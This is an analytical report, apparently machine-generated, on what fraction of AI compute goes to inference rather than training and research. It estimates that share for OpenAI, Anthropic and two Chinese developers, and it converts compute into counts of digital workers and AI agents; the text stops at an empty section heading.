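# The share of AI compute used for inference after full automation of labour

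## What the inference share is and why full automation raises the question

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, and whoever controls the chips has to decide what to use them for. Part of the capacity goes into making AI models, which engineers call training, and part goes into running the models that exist, which they call inference. The inference share is, roughly, the fraction that goes into running them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, split its capacity about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development.)

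For a company that sells software, this is an ordinary business decision. It becomes a question about the whole economy if AI systems come to do all the work people do now, because the chips that run AI would then be the workforce. Economists and forecasters have tried to estimate how large that workforce could be and how fast an economy that depends on it would grow. Their estimates include assumptions, often unstated, about what fraction of computing power goes to running models and whether that fraction stays constant.

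Compute is computing power used for AI. One can count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in chips, usually in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor.

### A fixed cost and a running cost

A modern AI model is a long list of numbers called weights, often trillions of them. Training sets these weights. The developer feeds data through the model, measures the errors, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Inference is running the trained model. Chips load the weights, take in a question or a task, and compute an answer. Each new question or task takes more chip time.

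*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's technical paper on a model of AI and economic growth, treats training compute as a fixed cost and inference compute as a variable cost that recurs with every use. Training yields a non-rival good, meaning that one user's copy of the weights takes nothing away from anyone else's. An ordinary firm has much the same cost structure, since it pays once to research and develop a product and then pays for each unit it makes.

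A trained AI model can be copied, but nobody can educate one surgeon and copy her. In a post on what it calls the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI, Epoch AI observes that developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. Because every copy benefits from the training, developers can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person. Once the training run ends, the same chips are free to run copies. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, that these chips could run "millions" of copies at once. If each task needs a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can take on only one hundredth as many tasks.

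### Why the split needs a third part

Splitting compute into training and inference leaves out most of what happens before a model exists. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic training data, tests of ideas that may lead nowhere, and models that the developer never releases. By their figures, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of it paid for the final training runs of released models. "Training" can therefore mean either the final run or everything that leads up to it as well, and for OpenAI in 2024 the two meanings differ by about a factor of ten. Research compute means the compute used for experiments, generating training data, and running AIs that do AI research, but not for final training runs.

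A second difficulty is that much of training and research consists of running models. The clearest example is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Technically, the attempts are inference. Denain and Wu's cost estimates assume that chips achieve a smaller fraction of their peak speed in reinforcement learning than in earlier stages of training, because reinforcement learning is inference-heavy.

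Forethought describes an older example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. Two copies of the current network played 25,000 games against each other, each looking ahead with a search procedure that called the network thousands of times. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the combined output of network and search, and repeated the process with the improved version. Because this kind of training uses inference, Forethought separates inference during training from inference at deployment.

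AIs also help to build other AIs. By June 2026, OpenAI's heaviest internal users of Codex, its coding agent, were each regularly generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day, the equivalent of two and a half agents running nonstop. To the extent that this work goes into the next model, the chips behind it are running a finished model to make a new one.

### The convention

This report classifies compute by its purpose rather than by what the chip is doing at a given moment, because the economic question is whether a chip adds to output now or improves the models that will produce output later. Inference compute (I) is compute that runs a finished model to serve users or produce goods. The inference share, s, is I divided by total compute. The training share, q, is the fraction used for everything else, including research, so q = 1 − s.

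| What the chips do | Do they run an existing model? | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Answer customers, or do other work that somebody uses or buys | Yes | s |
| Carry out the final training run of a model | Partly | q |
| Produce the attempts in reinforcement learning | Yes | q |
| Generate artificial training data | Yes | q |
| Run experiments and train models that stay unreleased | Partly | q |
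| Run AIs that do AI research | Yes | q |

An AI that looks for new drugs therefore counts towards s, and an AI that looks for a better training algorithm counts towards q, even if both are copies of the same model on identical chips. Many AIs may be running even when s is low, because many of them may be working on AI research.

If K is the stock of chips, sK chips do inference and qK do the rest. In the growth models, training compute (T) accumulates because each period's training adds to what the AI model has already received, whereas inference compute does not carry over to later periods. A growth model with no separate category for research adds all of qK to T.

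Some cases are hard to classify under any rule. The GATE paper mentions developers who update a model after its release, unfinished versions that go into service while training continues, and techniques that change the weights while the model is answering. A developer may also later train on records of its customers' conversations. It is sensible then to count the conversation as inference, since it served a customer at the time, and only the later training towards q.

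Published figures rarely follow this convention. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), for instance, starts from an estimate that training took about 40% of compute in 2024, and groups the remaining 60% as "inference and other", which includes research experiments, synthetic data generation and the in-house use of models for research. This implies that s was at most 60% in 2024, but doesn't give a lower bound.

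The inference share also depends on whose compute is counted. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is used by others than the leading developers, so one developer's share can't be taken as the world's. It is also unclear which chips to count for a single developer, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that including or excluding those chips may change a developer's total by 10 to 25%. There is some reason to exclude them when studying how a developer chooses its inference share, because the developer may be unable to switch them to research.

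The inference share can also depend on whether it is measured in spending, chips or operations performed, since research chips often sit idle between experiments. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while ordinary compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The AI workforce can therefore grow much faster than the number of chips, even if the share of chips used for inference stays constant. Here, s is the inference share of chip capacity unless a source uses another measure.

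### What full automation changes

Full automation means that AI systems, with robots where needed, can do every economically valuable task that people do. Whether an economy ever gets there depends partly on how complex those tasks can be. *AGI Scenarios* models an economy in which technology automates increasingly complex tasks. In this model, if the tasks people can do have no limit on complexity, and enough of them are very complex, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, automation can eventually cover everything people can do, and wages collapse.

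Today, a developer that moves chips from inference to training sells less AI service. Its customers pay more, wait, or use a weaker model, but people still do most of the world's work. After full automation, the same move reduces the AI labour available for production across the economy in exchange for better AI labour later.

The argument for very fast growth depends on this workforce. Epoch AI makes the argument in a post that estimates how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. It argues that labour limits growth, and that the human population cannot double in a year, but the number of AI chips can and recently has. If AI can fully substitute for people, the workforce can grow as fast as the number of chips, and the economy could grow many times faster than it does now. A digital worker is the amount of running AI that does as much of a task as one human worker, so the number of digital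 workers is sK divided by the number of chips each one needs.

*Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, starts from a stock of 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and roughly estimates that one H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models could already do. If every chip ran inference, that would equal 8 million workers, or about 1% of the world's knowledge workers. With an inference share s of 0.5, the figure is 4 million, and with 0.1 it is 800,000 (own arithmetic). The chip stock has grown a great deal since then. According to Epoch AI's documentation, Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But the example shows that AI could become able to do every task well before there are enough chips for it to do most of the work. In that interval, the inference share affects how soon the digital workforce overtakes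 the human one.

Raising s from one half to its maximum of 1 only doubles the workforce, the same gain as one year of growth in a chip stock that doubles annually. Lowering s can shrink the workforce by any factor. At s = 0.05, the workforce is one twentieth the size the chips could support. There is also a slower effect through q, because more training raises what each unit of inference achieves.

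All of this assumes that chips are the scarce input. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) acknowledges that the model lets disembodied AIs replace labour in every task, even though in practice they would probably need robots and other equipment. If robots were scarcer than chips, a higher inference share would add little to physical output.

### Three meanings of "constant"

Some authors hold the share fixed to keep the equations short, though few say so outright. The clearest case is Epoch AI's train-once-deploy-many post, which describes an economy of AIs that make computer chips and assigns a fraction q of the chips to training and 1 − q to inference. The worked example sets q at one half without arguing for that value, and Epoch AI calls it a toy model. *Compute as People* also openly assumes that all compute goes to inference, which it uses to get an upper bound. A footnote in Epoch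 AI's estimate of OpenAI's digital workers puts inference at 44% of the company's compute, but this is a snapshot that implies nothing about later years.

A constant share can also be derived rather than assumed. Within limits, developers can reach the same performance with more training and less inference, or the reverse. Suppose that one percent more training compute always raises output per unit of inference by c percent (c is the training elasticity). The cheapest mix then keeps training and inference in a fixed proportion, and they cost the same if c is 1. This result depends on c staying constant. In other models, the optimal split can change over time. In GATE, a planner chooses the split to maximise the long-run value of consumption, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* cites the model as giving training 90% of compute in 2024 and 70% in 2028.

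The constant share may instead be a forecast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* keeps training's share of compute at 40% through 2025 and 2026, then lowers it to 30% at the start of 2027 and 20% by the end of that year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also has the split changing, with the leading company concentrating its compute on automating research.

Simplifying assumptions, results of cost minimisation and forecasts need different checks. Testing a simplifying assumption means changing it and seeing whether the result still holds. In Epoch AI's toy economy, growth accelerates for any q strictly between 0 and 1, so the choice of one half matters little to that result. A count of digital workers, however, changes in proportion to s. Checking a result of cost minimisation requires evidence about c. Checking a forecast only requires waiting, at least for the years before full automation.

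Nobody can observe the inference share after full automation yet, because no economy has reached that state. The evidence consists of present data and models. The present data come from companies that sell to human customers and employ human researchers, and both facts probably influence how they divide their chips. The data are also scarce. Denain and Wu note that companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute, and their own comparison covers three firms. They could include two of these only because the firms had published their accounts in order to go public.

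## How AI developers divide their compute now

Rough estimates of the inference share s for four AI developers range from about 5% to about 50%. The share rose at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025 and fell at Anthropic between early 2025 and early 2026. Nearly all of the evidence is about money rather than chips, and it comes from press reports, leaked accounts and company prospectuses.

### OpenAI's move towards inference

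OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure, 1.9 gigawatts, into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), assuming that OpenAI added chips in the same mix as Nvidia sold them. This gives a fairly reliable value of K for one company, but it doesn't show how the chips are used, so the split between inference and other uses has to be estimated from spending.

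Press reports put OpenAI's cloud compute bill for 2024 at $6.8 billion. If about $5 billion of this went to research and development, as Denain and Wu estimate, $1.8 billion remains for inference, or 26% (own arithmetic). Sacra, which researches private companies, puts OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which summarises internal documents obtained by The Information, the cost of running the models quadrupled that year. Inference would therefore have cost $2.1 billion in 2024, or 31% of that year's bill.

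In 2025 the bill rose to $16.3 billion, and $8.4 billion is 52% of that. This agrees with the roughly even split in Epoch AI's chip users explorer. Epoch AI has also used lower figures of 44% in its estimate of OpenAI's digital workers and about 40% in *Can AI companies become profitable?* All three are based on press reports or other public estimates of spending.

OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked in 2026, suggest an even lower share. Where's Your Ed At first published them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, after the Financial Times had verified them. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports that research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, while the cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of serving customers, rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion.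 Research and development includes salaries, so these totals don't give the split of compute directly. The payments to Microsoft, then OpenAI's main supplier of chips, give a closer estimate. Cape Fear Advisors's *OpenAI, adding it up* lists 2025 payments to Microsoft of $10.59 billion for research and development, $6.05 billion for cost of revenue and $0.53 billion for sales and marketing. If all of these payments were for compute, and only the cost of revenue was inference, s was 35% (own arithmetic).

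That is a rough proxy, because OpenAI also rented chips from other companies, and some of the money may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue rather than payment for chips. Only about 50 million of OpenAI's more than 900 million weekly users pay, so it also matters where OpenAI books the cost of serving free users. If Sacra's $8.4 billion is right, inference cost more than OpenAI's total cost of revenue, so OpenAI must have booked some of it under another heading.

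A reasonable estimate of inference's share of compute spending is therefore 35 to 52% for 2025, compared with 26 to 31% for 2024. The share probably rose, but at the low end of the 2025 range it hardly changed. Using the higher figure for each year, total compute spending grew 2.4-fold and inference's share grew 1.7-fold, so inference spending grew fourfold (own arithmetic).

Inference's share of chips may also have risen less than its share of spending. The Decoder reports that demand for ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services exceeded expectations in 2025, and that OpenAI had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice. A dollar spent on inference then bought fewer chips than a dollar spent on research under an older contract.

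### Anthropic's move away from it

Anthropic made its prospectus public in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses it to calculate how much of the company's compute spending went to serving customers. In the first half of 2025, serving customers accounted for at most $1.02 billion of the $2.33 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure, or 44%. In the first half of 2026, it accounted for at most $2.38 billion of $8.95 billion, or 27%.

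These percentages leave out free use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which counts as inference here because somebody uses the output. Tom's Hardware estimates the cost of free access at no more than $119 million and $640 million in the two periods. Adding it raises the upper limits on s to 49% and 34% (own arithmetic). The rest went to training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude. Some of that internal use is presumably ordinary office work, which would also count towards s, but the published figures don't separate it.

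An older estimate by Epoch AI covers the whole of 2025. It combines one report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training with another that its gross margin was 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. That margin implies that Anthropic spent the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, on serving customers, which makes s about 40%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the prospectus gives a total of $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure that year, somewhat more than the $6.8 billion in the press reports, which would lower s to 37%. Subtracting the first-half figures from the full-year figures gives about 34% for the second half of 2025 (own arithmetic). Based on these mixed sources, and excluding free users, the share fell from 44% to 34% to 27% in three successive half-years.

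The fall came despite strong demand. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, and the company states in the prospectus that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had. Its spending on serving them grew only 2.3-fold, so each dollar of that spending brought in about six times as much revenue as a year earlier (own arithmetic). Cheaper inference accounts for part of this increase. Anthropic also seems to have kept most of its chips for research while customers waited, although Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

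MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers whose accounts Denain and Wu used, spend a much smaller fraction on inference. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $38 million on inference and $142 million on research and development compute in the first three quarters of 2025. The figures for Z.ai were $9 million and $183 million in the first half of the year. Z.ai's revenue in that half-year was only $27 million, so it had few customers.

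The table collects these estimates. The shares are own arithmetic from the sources above, and the Anthropic rows for single half-years include free users.

| Developer | Period | Inference ($ billion) | All compute ($ billion) | Inference share s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 1.8–2.1 | 6.8 | 26–31% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 6.1–8.4 | 16.3–17.2 | 35–52% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | at most 1.14 | 2.33 | at most 49% |
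| Anthropic | 2025 | 2.7 | 6.8–7.3 | 37–40% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | at most 3.02 | 8.95 | at most 34% |
| MiniMax | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.038 | 0.180 | 21% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 0.009 | 0.192 | 5% |

### How much of the rest is final training runs

The remaining compute, q, is mostly not training in the narrow sense. Final training runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, by Denain and Wu's estimates. The companies' accounts supply the denominator for the two Chinese firms. The numerator is harder, because what outsiders can estimate about a training run is usually the number of operations and not its price. Denain and Wu convert one into the other:

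cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The term in brackets is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour. Peak speed is taken from the chip's specification, which gives 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the Nvidia H800. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour needs about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. The same run costs $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, and $5.6 million at 15% and $3.00 (own arithmetic).

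So the result can be off by about a factor of two in either direction even if the FLOP count is right. Reinforcement learning adds more uncertainty, because the article gives its utilisation as 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix, and the lower range makes the same run two to five times as expensive. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's ratio falls to 12.2%, close to the other two, but this is an underestimate because the denominator still includes research spending on Hailuo.

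Denain and Wu consider whether companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by copying what works, which would raise the share of their spending that goes to final runs. MiniMax's ratio fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. With only three companies and such wide error bars, I wouldn't read much into the differences. The evidence is stronger that all three companies spent most of the money on something other than the final runs.

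Final runs account for a larger fraction of the operations than of the money, since research chips are idle more often.

### One company, the frontier developers or the world

The share of compute that goes to training depends on the total it is measured against. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, which was a tenth of its spending on research and development compute and about 7% of its total compute spending. OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, when the world had perhaps 6.7 million, so its final training runs used something like 0.4% of the world's AI compute (own calculation, which applies a share of spending to a count of chips).

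Even a single company's inference share depends on which chips are counted. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, which may amount to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. If OpenAI's inference share is 50% without those chips, it is 60% with them (own arithmetic). Anthropic pays for the compute when cloud companies serve its models, so its bill already includes that inference, and the two companies' shares are not quite comparable.

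OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The range depends mainly on how long chips take to go into service after they are sold. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million would have been running if the delay was three months, or 12 million if it was six. The share is probably still below half if the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta are included.

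Much of the rest belongs to Google and Meta, which together own about a third of the world's AI compute. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Third-party estimates suggest that about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025 went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Other chips run freely downloadable language models or serve smaller developers, and some are used for images, biology or robotics. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown.

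Without an estimate of how everybody outside the three companies divides their compute, the world's inference share could fall anywhere in a wide range. If the three companies use 25% of the world's compute and devote 40% of it to inference, their inference is 10% of the world total. The world's inference share would then be 10% if everybody else only did research, and 85% if everybody else only ran finished models (own arithmetic). The share is surely nearer the upper end, since recommender systems and cloud services mostly run finished models. Ranking posts in a feed counts as inference under the definition used here, but it isn't what most people have in mind when they imagine a workforce of AIs, and a company couldn't hire people to do it at that scale or speed.

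The choice of denominator may matter less in a few years. OpenAI's compute capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, and the world's grew about threefold. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. More recent figures on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page still show the two companies growing faster than the total. Compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while the capacity of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold. Spending understates the growth in capacity, since a dollar buys more compute each year. If this continued, the way these two companies divide their compute would largely determine the split for the world.

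### Whether demand will force the share up

Customers might want so much inference that developers have to move chips out of research. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people seem to want. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models process and produce.

The supply estimate covers Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025, about 3.4 million of them, and assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, a large model that anyone can download. The model first processes the whole input at once, at a speed limited by how fast the chip can calculate. It then produces the answer one token at a time, which requires reading the weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed is usually the limit. Epoch AI modelled both stages and adjusted its calculations to fit 111 benchmark runs on real hardware. It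 estimated that the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000, which are typical of long agent tasks.

This estimate assumes s = 1 but covers only about 40% of the world's chip capacity. If s is really 40% and the other chips were as efficient, the two simplifications would cancel and the range would not change (own arithmetic). Older chips are less efficient, so the true range is probably somewhat lower.

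Epoch AI has only proxies for demand. One extrapolates from token use by software engineers at Apple and Meta to every engineer who uses AI daily, which gives 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers have each been growing about tenfold a year, while the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is likely if these trends continue, especially for tasks with long inputs, and that it would raise the price of the best models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. It also warns that the sizes of the models producing today's tokens are unknown. Small models use less compute per token, so a tenfold rise in tokens may need much less than ten times the compute.

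Taken at face value, though, these growth rates imply that demand would outgrow supply by a factor of 2.9 each year. Raising s from 40% to 100%, which would end all research, would multiply supply by 2.5, enough to keep up with demand for only about ten months (own arithmetic). After that, prices would have to rise, or developers would need more chips or models that need less compute.

Later evidence is mixed. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year. Li estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which suggests that supply is growing faster than 3.4-fold for the tasks where Epoch AI expected the worst shortage. In late 2026, The Information ran the headline "Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates". Falling rents would be unlikely in a general shortage, although they could occur alongside a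 shortage of the newest chips.

### A constant share or a drift

OpenAI planned to shift its spending back towards training. In February 2026 it expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, nearly $440 billion of it on training, according to The Decoder. That leaves about 34% for inference. For 2026 alone, it planned to spend $32 billion on training, and Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference. Inference would then account for about 31% of the total, down from between 35% and 52% the year before (own arithmetic).

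These plans are already out of date. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised the total for compute it had given investors by more than 40% within five months. The Information later reported that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, up from the $25 billion forecast in February. OpenAI might not divide the extra money in the same proportions as in the original plan.

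By contrast, Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) shows inference rising from 26% of spending on AI platform services in 2022 to 59% in 2025, and forecasts 72% in 2030. Spending on these services totalled $39 billion in 2025. Most businesses that buy them will never train a large model, so inference's share of this market should rise as more businesses adopt AI. The forecast is therefore consistent with OpenAI's plans.

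The frontier developers' record is too short to show a trend. OpenAI has two annual figures and a plan that it has since revised. Anthropic has figures for three half-years, one of which combines figures from different sources. The inference share varies enough within each series to rule out a strictly constant share, at least in spending, but it moved in opposite directions at the two companies, so they show no common trend.

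The data fit a roughly constant s for OpenAI and Anthropic if the true Anthropic figures lie near their upper limits. In that case, assuming s = 40% throughout would have been wrong by a factor of about one and a half at most. Over the same period, each company's compute spending more than doubled every year, so for a count of digital workers over the next year or two, an error of that size in s matters less than the growth of K. The assumption would be badly wrong for Z.ai.

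Extending the approximation over decades is much harder to justify. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026), while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If both rates held, final training runs would go from using 0.4% of the world's compute in 2024 to needing all of it in a little over ten years (own arithmetic), so at least one of the rates has to change before then.

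When demand exceeds a developer's plans, the share of its compute used for inference can rise or fall. OpenAI and Anthropic both had more customers than they had planned for. OpenAI bought expensive extra capacity to serve them and its inference share rose, while Anthropic's fell as it put most of its new compute into research.

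## Estimates of how many digital workers the chips could run

Converting an inference share into a number of workers also requires knowing how many chips it takes to do one person's work. Epoch AI has estimated the number of digital workers in two ways. In October 2025 it counted the tokens that OpenAI's chips could produce in a day and got a median of 7 million digital workers. In October 2026 it based its estimate on chip memory and world chip production through 2027, and got 33 to 171 million AI agents. The second figure isn't an update of the first, because the two cover different chips, use different units and make different assumptions about the inference share.

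### Converting tokens into working days

For the 2025 estimate, Epoch AI started with 1.1 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI (90% interval 800,000 to 1.4 million). It assigned 44% of them, or about 480,000, to inference, based on press reports of OpenAI's spending. An H100 can do at most 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so 480,000 of them could do about 8 × 10²⁵ in a day. Epoch AI assumed they run at 5 to 30% of peak speed in practice and arrived at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day, which is about 12% of the 8-bit peak (own arithmetic).

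The number of tokens the chips could produce depends on how many operations (FLOP) each token takes. A model does about two operations for each weight it uses to produce a token. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5, its main model at the time, but Epoch AI guessed that it uses 50 to 300 billion weights per token, which means 100 to 600 billion FLOP. At that rate, the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

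Epoch AI also estimated the number of tokens from usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens a day. Software that calls OpenAI's models directly might add a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined this estimate with its other one and got a median of 19 trillion. Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, a little over 30 trillion a day, so the figure for OpenAI is at least plausible.

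Only the first of these two routes uses the 44% inference share, so an error in that figure would affect only part of the estimate. The second counts the tokens customers received, regardless of how many chips produced them, so it can't show what would happen if OpenAI moved more chips to inference.

The number of tokens in a day's work is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI first based its estimate on the speed of human thought, which it put at about 380 words per minute. That is 182,000 words over eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by 80 million people. This assumes that a token from GPT-5 achieves as much as a token's worth of human thinking.

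The other conversion uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures which tasks AI models can complete and how long the same tasks take people. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

Epoch AI combined the two conversions because the value of a token varies widely between tasks. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median implies 2.7 million tokens per working day (own arithmetic). This is in the middle of METR's range and eleven times the figure from thinking speed.

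The estimate by caseymilkweed gives a rough check. If an H100 needs half an hour to do an hour of expert work, it can do 48 hours of work in a day, or six eight-hour working days. OpenAI's 480,000 inference chips would then equal 2.9 million workers (own arithmetic). This is surprisingly close to Epoch AI's median for such crude methods, but both estimates rely on METR's software tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they used separate data.

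Some older forecasts estimate the number of digital workers by dividing compute by the computing power of a human brain. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is about 500 times lower than its own estimate, but it is about 70 times lower than a median of 7 million workers, or 20 times lower if each brain runs for only eight hours a day (own arithmetic).

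Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. Epoch AI still thinks this is too few to cause explosive growth, even if AI could fully replace people, because the world's working population is about two orders of magnitude larger. The count also covers only tasks that AI models could already do, a restriction that still matters for much newer models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

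### Why the later estimate starts from memory

An AI agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, using tools and reading the results. At every step it has to take account of everything that came before, such as its instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier steps. The chips keep the intermediate results of processing this material in a cache, because recalculating them at every step would be very wasteful. More than 85% of the tokens that agents used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, came from cached text, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

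A cached token needs very little calculation, but it occupies memory for as long as the agent may need it. Many agents can share one copy of the model's weights on a group of chips, but each agent needs its own cache. On long tasks, the chips can run out of memory or memory bandwidth while much of their arithmetic capacity is idle. An estimate of the number of agents based on FLOP can then be far too high.

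In 2025, Epoch AI could account for this only by assuming that chips run at a low fraction of their peak speed. It acknowledged that a better method for long tasks would model memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read from memory, as the AI 2027 forecast had done. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

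*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article about the index, describes the workload behind it, in which each agent has 262,000 tokens in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones with each request. On this workload, Nvidia's GB300 chip can do eight times as much as the older H200, although its advantage in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which by mid-2026 supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents but only half of its peak compute. The index measures potential rather than actual performance. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the throughput that Epoch AI calculated.

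Memory also limits how many chips manufacturers can make. AI chips need advanced processor dies, a special packaging process and high-bandwidth memory. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory, but only about 12% of the advanced processor dies, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. A forecast of memory shipments is therefore a reasonable guide to the number of chips.

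*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates how many GB300-equivalent chips could be made with the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies that by the number of agents one chip can run at the same time. The result, reported in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is 33 to 171 million agents for the best current models. Some of these chips will start running after 2027 because data centres take time to build.

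An agent in this estimate is one model session that runs without a break. A week has 168 hours, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so the agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. But an hour of an agent's time can be worth more or less than an hour of a person's, depending on how fast and how well the agent works. METR's conversion avoids this problem for the tasks it covers, because it starts from finished tasks.

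Using benchmark results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many as with the best models (own arithmetic). Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives one such result, 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300. If Li and Bye used this result, their forecast assumes about 33 million GB300-equivalents, each of which could run only one to five agents based on the best models (own arithmetic).

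That benchmark may also overstate performance on long tasks. Its requests average about 27,000 tokens, according to NVIDIA, which is roughly a tenth of the cache in Li's index.

Li and Bye don't mention setting aside any chips for training or research when they count agents, so in effect they assume that all the chips run inference (s = 1). At s = 0.44, the range would be 15 to 75 million agents, which would work as many hours as about 60 to 300 million people (own arithmetic).

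They do use a lower share when they estimate revenue. If paying customers used only 20% of the compute, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. By comparison, the leading developers would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if their revenue kept growing fivefold a year. At current prices, $1 trillion of sales would use only 4 to 8% of the compute (own arithmetic). The inference share could therefore be low because developers have too few customers, even if they want to sell more. Falling prices would raise the 4 to 8% figure, since each dollar of sales would buy more inference.

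### How much a higher inference share can add

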